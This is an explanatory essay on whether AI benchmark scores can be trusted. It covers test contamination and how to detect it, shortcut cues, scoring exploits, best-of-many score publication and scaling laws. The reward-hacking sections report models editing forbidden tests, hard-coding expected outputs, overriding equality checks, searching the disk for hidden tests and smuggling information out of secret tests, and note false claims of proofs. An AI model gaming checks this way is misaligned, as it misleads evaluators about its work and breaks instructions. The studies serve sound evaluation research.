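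A claim of discovery can also fail because the answer was already published, even if the answer is correct and useful. In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom, who had listed the problems as open, replied that "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved them. This was valuable, and mathematicians had overlooked some of the papers for years, but it was evidence of skill at searching the literature rather than proving theorems.

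## The objection that the test was in the training data

A model can also learn a published answer during training, without looking anything up. A critic may therefore discount a high score by saying that the test was in the training data.

A test is contaminated if its questions were in the training data. Even then, the model may not have memorized them, or it may have memorized the answers and also be able to work them out.

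### Degrees of contamination

Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026) use a school problem about Jack's books in *The Illusion of Reasoning*. Six books make a stack 12 inches thick, and 80 pages take up an inch, so the average book has 160 pages. A developer's training data could reveal this problem more or less completely.

| What the training data contains | Example | What a model could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
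| The exact item | Jack's problem as published, with the answer 160 | The answer to this question |
| A paraphrase | The same problem about Maria's six volumes, with the same numbers | The same answer, whatever the wording |
| A published solution | A blog post that works out 12 × 80 = 960 and 960 ÷ 6 = 160 | The answer and a method |
| Heavy practice on the type | Thousands of other problems about stacks and pages | A method or template, but not this answer |

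The first three rows are contamination in the usual sense, while the fourth is contamination only in a looser sense. Nwadike and colleagues call training on a benchmark's practice problems "task contamination" and treat it as less severe than training on the test items. It is hardly cheating, since GSM8K and many other benchmarks come with practice problems for this purpose. But it matters to anyone who wants to know how a model performs without practice, which is why ARC Prize objects to dense training on ARC-like puzzles.

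Even a leaked test item may not raise the score much. Suppose that a share c of the questions leaked, that the model remembers all of their answers, and that without the leak it would have solved a share a of both the leaked questions and the rest. Then:

score = c + (1 − c) × a

inflation = score − a = c × (1 − a)

If a fifth of the questions leaked and a model memorized all their answers, a model that would otherwise score 30% gains 14 percentage points, but one that would otherwise score 95% gains only 1. The real gain is usually smaller, because models don't memorize everything they train on. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier research in which a single copy of a test in the training data barely affected the score.

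### Searching for the text

The most direct check is to search the training data for long runs of words from the test. This needs access to the data, which most developers keep secret, and it misses paraphrases. It can also raise false alarms, such as when the training data includes a Wikipedia article quoted in a reading test but not the test's questions about it.

Outsiders can search the web for the test questions instead. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, did this in March for MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They took nine questions from each subject, 513 in all, and searched for the opening of each one. They flagged a question if the top five results contained both the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. They flagged 13.8% of all the questions, and 18.1% of those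 in science, technology and mathematics.

The overall figure is a reasonable estimate of how much of MMLU is easy to find online. The figures for single subjects are much less reliable because the samples are small. For example, the 66.7% for philosophy is six questions out of nine. Also, a page online in 2026 may not have been in an earlier model's training data.

Reddy M and Karmakar also estimate the inflation at 3.0 to 5.4 percentage points, depending on the category. They calculated these figures, rather than measuring them, by multiplying the models' accuracy by the share of flagged questions and then by 0.4. Under this formula, the estimated inflation rises with a model's accuracy, even though a model that can already answer nearly everything has the least to gain from a leak.

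### Asking the model to fill in what is missing

Another method needs only the ability to send the model questions. The tester hides one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question, tells the model which option is correct, and asks it to write the hidden one. The exact wording of a wrong option can't be worked out from knowledge of the subject, so an exact match on a long and unusual option is strong evidence that the model has seen the item.

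Reddy M and Karmakar tried this on their 513 questions with six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B. On average, the models reproduced 14.2% of the hidden options exactly and matched at least half the words in 45.8%. The researchers also hid one word of the question itself, which the models supplied 47.4% of the time. They counted a question as contaminated for a model if it matched at least half the words of the hidden option or supplied the hidden word. By that definition, an average of 72.5% of the questions were contaminated.

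That number is almost certainly too high, because the study compares the hidden-word results with a success rate of about 0.002%, which is what a model would get by drawing words at random from its vocabulary. Anyone who knows some geography can complete "Canberra is the capital of ___" without having seen the test. Wrong options can be predictable too. If the visible ones are "increases" and "stays the same", the hidden one is probably "decreases". A fair baseline would come from running the same probes on newly written questions, which the study didn't do.

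DeepSeek-R1's results also look odd. It never reproduced a hidden word or option exactly, yet it had the highest rate of half-matches, 76.6%. Reddy M and Karmakar conclude that it had stored the meaning of the questions without their wording. A simpler explanation is that the software misread its replies. R1 tends to reason at length, and a long reply can easily contain half the words of an option without matching it exactly. The same fault could explain why R1 got only 29.2% of the original questions right in another part of the study, when guessing among four options gives 25%.

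That other part used 100 further questions, which GPT-4o rewrote to describe things indirectly instead of naming them. The six models' average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 54.5%. The study's breakdown by subject shows a larger average fall of 11.5 points, and the difference isn't explained. Accuracy may have fallen partly because the questions were less familiar to the models, but an indirect description also adds a step for a reader who has never seen the question. GPT-4o, which wrote the new versions, was the only model whose score didn't fall.

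### Testing for the published order

Oren and colleagues wanted a test that would rarely flag a model that hadn't trained on the benchmark. Their test uses the order of the benchmark's questions, which is usually arbitrary. Ten questions can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders, and a model that never saw the file is no more likely to favor the published order than any other. If the model did train on the file, it may assign the published order a higher probability.

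The tester divides the benchmark into about 50 sections and has the model calculate the probability of each section's text, first in the published order and then in many shuffled orders. If the published order is more probable than the average shuffled order consistently across sections, a standard statistical test gives the chance that a model not trained on the benchmark would produce such a difference.

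To test the method's sensitivity, Oren and colleagues trained a small model on text that included ten test sets, some once and others up to 100 times. The method detected every set that appeared at least ten times and missed all those that appeared once. In another experiment, the detection limit was around four copies. The method can't detect paraphrases or copies with shuffled questions, and it requires the model's probabilities, which companies often don't reveal.

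The method found little evidence of contamination in five open models on eight benchmarks. *MEGAVERSE* (2023), however, used multilingual benchmarks and reports signs of contamination in every model it tested except the base version of Gemma. One of the flagged benchmarks, XQuAD, has several questions about each passage. The published order keeps those questions together, so even an uncontaminated model could assign it a higher probability than a shuffled order. But that can't be the whole explanation, because it should have affected the Gemma base model too.

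### Cutting off the chain of thought

A reasoning model can show no signs of contamination because it solves altered questions just as well as the original ones. Lan and colleagues therefore prevent the model from reasoning. They start an open model's reply with the words that introduce a final answer, so it has to answer at once, and they instruct a commercial model to write only the answer. They then compare the model's success on the original problems and on reworded versions with new numbers, such as one about a 15-inch stack of five notebooks with 90 pages to the inch. Without this comparison, they couldn't distinguish memory from an ability to calculate silently.

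Researchers tested Qwen2.5-Math on altered versions of GSM8K's practice problems, which its developers say they used to train it. When it had to answer immediately, it got 42.3% of the problems right when they were reworded with the same numbers, but only 33.2% when the numbers were changed. On problems it couldn't have seen, changing the numbers made almost no difference (23.3% and 22.2%), so the new numbers didn't simply make the problems harder.

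Methods that look for exact wording did worse on paraphrases. Given only the first 40% of a competition problem it had trained on, the same model reached the right answer within 16 tries in 38.6% of cases. Rewording the problems lowered this to 19.1%.

With its chain of thought restored, Qwen2.5-Math solved 95.8% of the original GSM8K problems and 96.2% of the altered ones. It had certainly trained on the originals, but this hadn't raised its score. A positive result from this method is therefore weak evidence that a published score is too high, because developers usually let the model reason when they measure its score.

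Lan and colleagues turn each comparison into a "contamination confidence", C. They start from the p-value, p, which is the probability of a gap at least that large if the model were clean:

B = 1 ÷ (−e × p × ln p)

C = B ÷ (B + 1)

Here e is about 2.718. C stays at 0.5 if p is above about 0.37. The usual threshold of p = 0.05 gives a C of 0.71, and p = 0.01 gives 0.89. B is an upper limit on how strongly the gap favours contamination, so a C of 0.89 is roughly the highest probability of contamination that someone who started at even odds could justify, and the actual probability may be lower.

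GPT-4o got 0.86 on GSM8K's test questions and 0.98 on a harder set, MATH-500, while GPT-5.1 got about 0.55 on both. Lan and colleagues say they don't know why the models differ. Their version of the method also works only for problems whose numbers can be changed, and future commercial models may not follow an instruction to skip their reasoning.

### Comparing old items with fresh ones

Detection methods show whether a model has seen a test. To measure whether its score is too high, a tester can write new questions as hard as the old ones and subtract the model's score on the new set from its score on the old. Most of the work is making the two sets equally hard.

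Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They had people write 2,108 new problems, each with a set number of steps. Other people solved the problems without seeing the answers, and the team removed any problem on which the two answers differed. The team then made further checks and removed more problems to match the size of the answers in GSM8K, which left a set of 1,205 called GSM1k.

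The researchers then checked whether the new problems matched the old ones in GSM8K. Nineteen people asked to pick the one new problem out of a group of five were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Under a time limit, people solved slightly more new problems than old ones. Two language models trained on data from before GSM8K existed did about equally well on both sets.

The largest drops on the new problems were about 8%. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on them at almost every size, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's text tended to have larger drops, which suggests they had memorised part of it. But even the models with large drops could solve new problems. Phi-2 scored 6% lower and still got more than half of them right.

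The small drops of the leading models show that their published scores were about right, but not that their training data was clean, since a leak can add little to the score of a model that could solve 95% of the test without it. Zhang and colleagues suspected that strong models learn to solve such problems even if they have also seen the answers. Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and they thought it unlikely that the company had cleaned the data for that model alone.

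The order test had found no sign that Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model was trained on GSM8K's test questions. Both results could be correct if the model was trained on paraphrases of the questions, a single copy of them, or many similar problems. A clean result from one detection method therefore doesn't rule out an inflated score.

Questions that are new today may be in the training data of later models. To test commercial models, Zhang and colleagues had to send the problems to the companies that run those models, and they promised to publish the whole set by June 2025. Annual competitions supply new questions. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that tests models on mathematics contests as soon as the problems come out, and puts a warning beside the score of any model released after that.

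They found strong signs of contamination in the 2024 AIME, an American math competition with whole-number answers. Exams from different years can differ in difficulty, so comparing them is less exact than comparing GSM8K with GSM1k. But the best models also did well on newer and harder contests, such as CMIMC 2025. Leaked answers may have raised the models' AIME scores but weren't the main reason for them.

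By 2026 the same project was taking questions from new research papers. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 correctly answered 67.0% of 103 questions based on papers from January to April, and GPT-5.5 answered 74.1%. The models had no web access because they could have used it to find the papers.

### From the 2025 olympiad to the 2026 one

The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) gives some of the country's best school mathematicians six problems over two days and requires full proofs, each worth up to seven points. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested several leading reasoning models on the USAMO within hours of the problems' release in March 2025. Each model tried every problem four times, and former olympiad contestants marked the proofs.

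Seven of the eleven models eventually tested scored below 5%, and only one of their 168 solutions earned full marks. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 25%. An updated DeepSeek-R1 scored 30%, but it came out in May, after the problems had become public.

This supported the sceptics, since similar models were rivalling top students on contests like the AIME. But unlike the AIME problems, the USAMO problems were new and required proofs. The best models did well on new problems that needed only a numerical answer, so novelty alone can't explain the sharp drop in scores.

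The markers also noted that models often checked a few small cases and asserted that the pattern always held, or dismissed a crucial step in a proof as trivial. In one problem, the model QwQ worked out that every even number was a solution but gave 2 as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues blame this on its training, which had rewarded models for putting a single answer in a box.

Scores on later contests were much higher.

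| Contest | Date | Score | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| USAMO 2025 | March 2025 | About 25% | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | July 2025 | Just under 40% | The best models that MathArena tested |
| Putnam 2025, for undergraduates | December 2025 | 86% | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with extra software for writing proofs |
| USAMO 2026 | March 2026 | 95.2% | GPT-5.4 |

The contests differ, so the scores don't measure a steady rate of progress, but the two USAMO results are fairly comparable. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports an even larger increase, from just below 5%, apparently because it doesn't count Gemini 2.5 Pro as released before the 2025 contest. It also gives 98.2% for GPT-5.5 on the 2026 problems, but that model came out in April, after the contest, so GPT-5.4's score is safer evidence.

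The marking had changed too. Language models graded the 2026 proofs first, and people then reviewed every solution. In 2025, language models had graded proofs badly. OpenAI's o3-mini gave its own proofs 19.5 points out of 42, while human markers gave them 0.9. A year later, GPT-5.4's grades almost matched the human reviewers' grades, even for its own proofs. On the Putnam, the official jury marked the proofs, knowing that a machine had written them.

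Anyone who accepted the 2025 result because the problems were new should accept the 2026 result for the same reason. The models had probably trained on many older olympiad proofs, but the students who enter also practise on them.

The earlier complaint about false claims of success remained valid for longer. In 2025 the models nearly always claimed to have solved a problem, whether or not they had. *Beyond Benchmarks* describes a test that asks models to prove statements taken from new research papers and altered to be false. GPT-5.4, which had almost perfect marks on the olympiad, avoided claiming a proof in only 37.7% of cases, compared with 71.7% for GPT-5.5.

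### SWE-bench Verified and the tests that rejected correct answers

SWE-bench Verified gives a model 500 reported problems from real software projects and checks each repair by running a set of tests. In an audit published on 23 February 2026, OpenAI found leaks into training data, which can make a score too high, and badly written tests, which can make it too low. *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* (The Decoder) and *SWE-bench Verified* (Epoch AI, September 2026) both describe the audit.

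The audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. Because OpenAI chose problems with many failures, that percentage probably doesn't apply to the other 362.

The two faults can make each other worse. For example, a test may check for a function name that the bug report never mentions. A programmer who fixes the bug but uses another name fails, while a model that remembers the original fix passes. If all 82 faulty tests accepted only the original fix, a perfect programmer who had never seen the fixes would score only 83.6%. The real tests may be less strict, but on such items a model can gain more from memory than from skill.

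OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well, and Epoch has rated it "Flawed" since September. Replacing the problems with new ones would remove the leak, but the new tests could also reject correct answers, and someone would have to read the failed solutions to check whether they do.

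## The objection that the test was gamed

Some of SWE-bench Verified's tests rejected correct answers. Other tests accept answers they shouldn't, and critics then say that a high score was gamed.

People use "gamed" to mean three different things. The model may have used a shortcut, which is a cue in the question that gives the answer away. It may have exploited the scorer, for example by editing the file that checks its work. Or its developer may have tested many versions and published only the best score, in which case the model did nothing unusual. A tester can find a shortcut by removing the cue, and an exploit by reading the record of what the model did. But only the developer, or whoever runs the test, knows how many scores went unpublished.

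### The horse that read his questioners

In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse called Hans seemed to do arithmetic. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, asked him questions, and Hans tapped the answers with a hoof. He also appeared to read, spell, know the calendar and pick out the wrong note in a chord. He could answer other people too, so it seemed unlikely that von Osten was deliberately signaling the answers.

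In *Clever Hans* (1907), the psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested a horse, Hans, on questions whose answers the questioner knew and on questions whose answers nobody present knew. When the questioner could see the number on a card, Hans tapped it correctly in 98% of 42 tests. When only Hans could see it, he was right in 8% of 49. For sums, Hans's owner, von Osten, whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total. Hans got 3 of 31 right. Pfungst repeated each sum immediately with the answer known, and Hans got 29 of 31, so tiredness or stubbornness couldn't explain the failures.

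Pfungst then looked for the cue. With large blinders on, Hans was right in only 2 of the 35 tests in which he certainly couldn't see the questioner. When the questioner stepped into view, Hans was right in 89% of 56 tests while still wearing the blinders, so discomfort hadn't caused his errors. Pfungst watched von Osten closely and found that he was cueing Hans without knowing it. Von Osten leaned forward slightly after asking a question, and Hans began to tap. When Hans reached the right number, von Osten's head jerked up a little, and Hans stopped.

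Finally, Pfungst used the cue to produce wrong answers. He asked Hans to add 3 and 4 but stayed bent over until the fourteenth tap, and Hans answered 14. This is stronger evidence than the failures with blinders, because Hans could have failed those trials for many reasons, but few explanations other than the cue would predict an answer of 14.

Weak controls had misled earlier observers. Von Osten's own blinders were so small that Hans could sometimes see around them. In the 39 tests where nobody could tell whether he had seen the questioner, Hans answered correctly 72% of the time. Von Osten counted these as tests without sight and concluded that the horse didn't need to see anyone. Someone who rewords a benchmark question but leaves the cue in place can make the same mistake.

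### Answering without the whole question

The equivalent test for a language benchmark is a partial-input baseline. The tester hides a part of each item that people would need to answer it and trains a classifier on what remains. If the classifier does better than guessing, the remaining text probably contains a cue to the answer.

Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, applied this to BERT, a language model from Google. Each item contained a claim and a reason, and the model had to choose the assumption that connects them. In one item, the claim was that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason was that people can choose not to use it. The options were "Other search engines don't redirect to Google" and "All other search engines redirect to Google". The first is correct, but nobody could know that without seeing the claim and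 the reason.

BERT's best score was 77%, close to the 80% that people without training averaged. When Niven and Kao trained it on the options alone, it still reached 71%. One cue was the word "not". When only one option contained it, that option was correct 61% of the time.

The 71% score shows that the shortcut existed, but BERT might not have relied on it when it had the whole argument. Niven and Kao therefore added a copy of each item with the claim reversed, so that the other option became correct. In the example above, the claim becomes "Google is a harmful monopoly". Each option is now right once and wrong once, so its wording no longer helps identify the answer. BERT, trained on the original items, never scored above 53% on the reversed copies.

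"Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments" (Niven and Kao, 2019) concluded that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension. The conclusion is reasonable for a model trained on 1,210 items from the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, but it doesn't tell us much about later models.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, whose experiments with deleted nouns pointed to shortcuts rather than memorisation, also tested partial inputs. A simple classifier that used only the words and word pairs in the second sentence of each MNLI pair scored 54.3%, where guessing gives 33%. The same method scored 42% to 43% on ANLI, a dataset designed to exclude such cues. Current language models given only MNLI's second sentence kept between 26% and 51% of the advantage over guessing that they had with both sentences.

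On a set of yes/no questions about biomedicine, the models kept even more, 64% to 89%, when the researchers removed the passages containing the evidence. A classifier trained on the questions alone found no useful cue in them, so the models probably knew the answers already. That is a real ability, but it is different from drawing a conclusion from a passage.

Image tests have the same problem. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that four leading models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their accuracy across six image benchmarks when they received no images. Guessing could explain part of this. On a four-option test, a model that scores 80% with the images would keep 31% of that score by guessing alone. But the rest is large enough that a high score on these benchmarks is weak evidence that a model can interpret images.

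Such a success is not necessarily a trick. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the answer options from multiple-choice questions. GPT-5 got 55.7% right on a school science test (also called ARC, but unrelated to Chollet's puzzles). The researchers read 180 chains of thought from three of the models. Some relied on superficial cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled relevant facts, ruled out false statements or tried to infer the question. When a model inferred a question and answered correctly, its version matched the original in meaning 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it answered wrongly.

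A pupil who could reconstruct a science question from its answers would know some science. Balepur and colleagues can't rule out that the questions had leaked. Chains of thought also aren't always an accurate record of how a model reached its answer, as Claude's account of how it added numbers showed, but the ones in this study passed several checks, such as mentioning cues that the researchers had planted.

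Changing one answer option can also expose a shortcut. One question asked what would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Shown only the options, without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because it was the only thing not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, another correct answer, the model chose the glass bottle.

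If a model succeeds when it sees only part of each question, that therefore counts against the test more than against the model, because the model may have the ability being tested and still answer from the cue. To find out whether it has the ability, the tester has to remove the cue and leave the rest of the question intact, as Talman and Chatzikyriakidis did.

### Exploiting the scorer

A scoring rule usually measures something easier to check than the task itself. A programmer might want a function that recognises prime numbers, but the scorer checks only whether it gives the right answers for 7, 8 and 11. A function that stores those three answers will pass. Raising a score without doing the intended task is called reward hacking.

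Reinforcement learning can teach a model to game a test. Suppose that 1 in 100 attempts at a hard problem solves it honestly and 5 in 100 exploit the scorer. Five of the six rewarded attempts then reinforce the exploit. If 60 in 100 attempts at an easier problem solve it honestly and 5 in 100 still exploit the scorer, 12 out of 13 rewarded attempts reinforce solving it honestly. A model trained this way could learn to solve easy problems and cheat on hard ones.

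In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave leading models unseen programming problems in an environment where they couldn't get the answers. Nearly every model looked for them anyway. The models searched the project's history for the official fix, inspected the files that store that history, and searched the rest of the disk for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests. Most of these attempts were on the hardest problems.

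It is usually hard to tell how often a model cheats, because cheating and honest passes count the same in the score. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) solved this by making it impossible to pass honestly. It took programming tasks from existing benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the written descriptions. For example, a model might have to write a function that recognises primes, but pass a test that requires the function to classify 7 as not prime. The models were told to follow the description if it conflicted with the tests, so every pass violated their instructions.

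In the version based on SWE-bench, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in which one expected answer was wrong, and 54% of those in which two tests contradicted each other. On shorter, self-contained problems with one wrong answer, it passed only 2.9%. Models used four main methods:

- They edited the tests, although the instructions forbade it.
- They wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned whatever that test expected.
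- They counted how often a function had been called, so that it could give different answers to the same question.
- They returned an object that claims to be equal to anything, so every comparison succeeded.

Small changes to the set-up greatly reduced cheating. On the shorter problems with contradictory tests, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. On the SWE-bench version, letting models stop and report a faulty task cut its rate from 54% to 9%. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated successful cheating but also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks.

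These rates don't measure how much of an ordinary score comes from cheating. A model that cheats on 76% of impossible tasks might cheat on very few tasks that it can solve. GPT-5's high rate shows that it tends to cheat when honest work fails, though this tendency changes with the instructions it is given.

Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, though the newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports a clearer exception in Claude Opus 4.5, which succeeded 88.5% of the time on the benchmark's tasks and never used an exploit, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero used one in 13.9% of cases. So a high score alone isn't a reason to suspect cheating.

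### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating can make a measurement almost useless even when the testers catch it. The research organisation METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR (2026) reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model it had tested with its usual harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

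METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

How METR scores cheating can change a model's measured time horizon, which is the task length at which its success rate crosses 50%. Suppose that on ten long tasks a model succeeds honestly four times, fails three times and cheats three times. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if METR discards the tasks where it cheated, and 70% if cheating counts as success. These tasks are therefore beyond the model's time horizon under the first method and within it under the other two.

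Each method is flawed as a measure of programming ability. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, which nobody tested. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the tasks where it cheated left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the upper limit is 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. METR had few long tasks to begin with, since The Decoder reports that only five of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more.

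METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as robust. It judged that Sol wasn't far ahead of other leading models, based on the general trend and on other benchmark results that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

A critic who says that Sol's 270 hours don't count is therefore right, but 11.3 hours can't be taken as the true figure either. Testers would have to block the exploits and run the same tasks again to get a better estimate, as Pfungst did when he fitted larger blinders.

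### When cheating takes skill

Gui calls the search for hidden answers a learned shortcut, "not a sign of intelligence". This disqualifier argument is weaker than it seems. People learn most of their skills, so the fact that a model learned to do something in training doesn't show that doing it takes no intelligence.

Some exploits, such as deleting a failing test, take little skill. But returning an object that equals anything it is compared with requires knowing how the test compares answers and how to redefine equality in that programming language. If a person broke a scorer this way, we would think they were dishonest and good at programming.

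Legg and Hutter's formula for intelligence counts only the reward an agent receives, so by their definition an agent that gets its reward through a bug has succeeded completely. This is a problem for the definition, because the person who wrote the test wanted something else.

Finding the exploit takes real skill, but the resulting pass is hardly evidence that the model can fix the bug. Similarly, if a student picks the lock of the exam office to get the answers, her perfect chemistry paper isn't evidence that she knows chemistry. The exploit would work about equally well whether or not the model could have fixed the bug, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. If models cheat mainly when honest attempts fail, the pass may even count slightly against the ability.

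Anyone who wants to credit models for finding flaws in a scorer can test that skill directly, by giving them scorers with flaws of known difficulty and counting how many they find. Pfungst did something similar with Hans. He varied the distance between the horse and the questioner and found that Hans, who couldn't add, responded accurately to tiny head movements from up to three and a half metres away. Most people who watched Pfungst work with Hans never noticed those movements.

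### Publishing the best of many scores

A developer can inflate a model's score even if the model doesn't cheat. Suppose that a model's true score on some test is 1200, and that luck adds or subtracts 10 points with equal probability. A developer that tests it once will publish 1200 on average. If the developer tests five identical copies and publishes the best score, the chance that at least one gains 10 points is 1 − (1/2)^5, or about 97%, and the published score averages 1209.4 even though the model hasn't improved.

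Real errors vary more smoothly, so the best score keeps rising as the developer tests more copies. If the errors follow a bell curve, the average inflation depends on their standard deviation as follows.

| Identical copies tested | Inflation if the standard deviation is 5 points | Inflation if it is 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 15.4 |
| 27 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
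| 50 | 11.2 | 22.5 |

Academic results can have the same weakness. Niven and Kao report that BERT's 77% was the best of 20 training runs and that the median was 71%.

The best-known dispute about this concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores on a scale like chess's Elo ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies had tested many unreleased versions of their models there without having to publish the scores. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4.

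Nobody outside the company knows what those 27 versions scored, so Singh and colleagues ran their own experiment. They submitted two identical copies of a model under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

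LMArena, which runs the site, first replied that it publishes only the score of the model a developer releases, so nobody can just report the highest score from testing. Willison objected that a developer can still look at all the private scores and then release the model with the highest one.

A longer reply, LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, disputes the size of the effect. It argues that the 17-point difference between the two identical copies is just noise because their margins of error overlap. That is true, but a developer that publishes the better of two scores benefits from that noise. The stronger point is that more votes reduce the noise. LMArena estimates that testing 50 identical models with 3,000 votes each would inflate the best score by about 11 points, which is what the table gives for a standard deviation of 5. Singh and colleagues had reported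 much larger effects from a simulation, but their paper inconsistently gives about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. A gain of 50 points from 20 versions would require a standard deviation of about 27.

Some of that variation could be real. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the site's operators, distinguishes choosing a lucky score from choosing a better model, which it treats as a proper use of a benchmark. Suppose a developer tests ten versions whose true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and luck adds errors of the same size. The total standard deviation is √(10² + 10²) = 14.1, so the best of the ten will score about 22 points above average. Half of the variance comes from real differences, so on average half of the 22-point lead does too. The chosen model's score should fall by about 11 points when new people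 vote on it.

Fresh votes therefore remove the inflation without stopping developers from choosing their best model. Under LMArena's September 2025 policy, a model tested in private keeps a "preliminary" score until enough people have voted on it after its release. The policy also allows every developer to test several versions. LMArena maintains that its rules on private testing had been public since March 2024, while Singh and colleagues found no academic laboratory that had used private testing in the months they studied. Both could be right if few people knew about the option.

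New votes on LMArena can't show whether a developer has tuned its model to the site's users. Companies that test there also receive many of the users' requests, which they can train on. Singh and colleagues trained models with different amounts of Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 requests resembling those on the site. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it helped little on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard uses a language model as its judge instead of human voters, so the experiment doesn't show that scores on the site would rise as much. Even so, a developer that claims its model is generally better should be able to show the improvement on a test it didn't tune the model for.

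## The objection that the system is merely scaled up

A developer can also raise a model's score honestly, at great expense, by training a larger model on more text. Critics object that such a system is merely scaled up, and that it is no better at handling material it wasn't trained on.

Suppose a translation model trained on sales contracts fails on wills. Its developer adds a million wills to the training data, and the model now translates wills. It still fails on patents, so the developer adds a million patents. Each round makes another kind of document familiar without improving how the model handles unfamiliar ones. Benchmark scores would still rise steadily, because most test questions resemble something people have already written down. This objection doesn't depend on leaked questions or faulty scoring, and a critic who makes it can grant that the model is useful. The critic expects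 the gains to disappear when the test questions differ enough from the training data.

### What the scaling law predicts

Researchers who study scaling mostly measure prediction error, not ability. The error for one token, called the loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave it 25% has a loss of 1.39, and one that was certain and right has a loss of 0. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula to the results:

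L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the average loss per token.
- E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since many different words could follow "She opened the".
- A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters.
- B/D^β is the extra loss from having trained on only D tokens.
- A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers estimated from their models.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) lists the fitted values as E = 1.693, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849. With these values, the formula gives the following losses for two DeepMind models and a hypothetical model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters and data.

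| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | A/N^α | B/D^β | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.053 | 0.221 | 1.967 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.920 |
| Imaginary model | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.039 | 0.074 | 1.806 |

Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so the imaginary model would need a hundred times as much computation as Chinchilla. For that price, it would halve the avoidable part of the loss, from 0.227 to 0.113. (A later refit by Epoch AI puts E at 1.817, so the third decimal place means little, but it ranks Gopher and Chinchilla in the same order.)

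Earlier work had advised developers to use extra computation mostly to make models larger. With ten times the computation, they should make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion, and *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate their work, reports that other groups have found much the same. Chinchilla, which was a quarter of Gopher's size and needed about the same computation, outperformed it on a wide range of tests.

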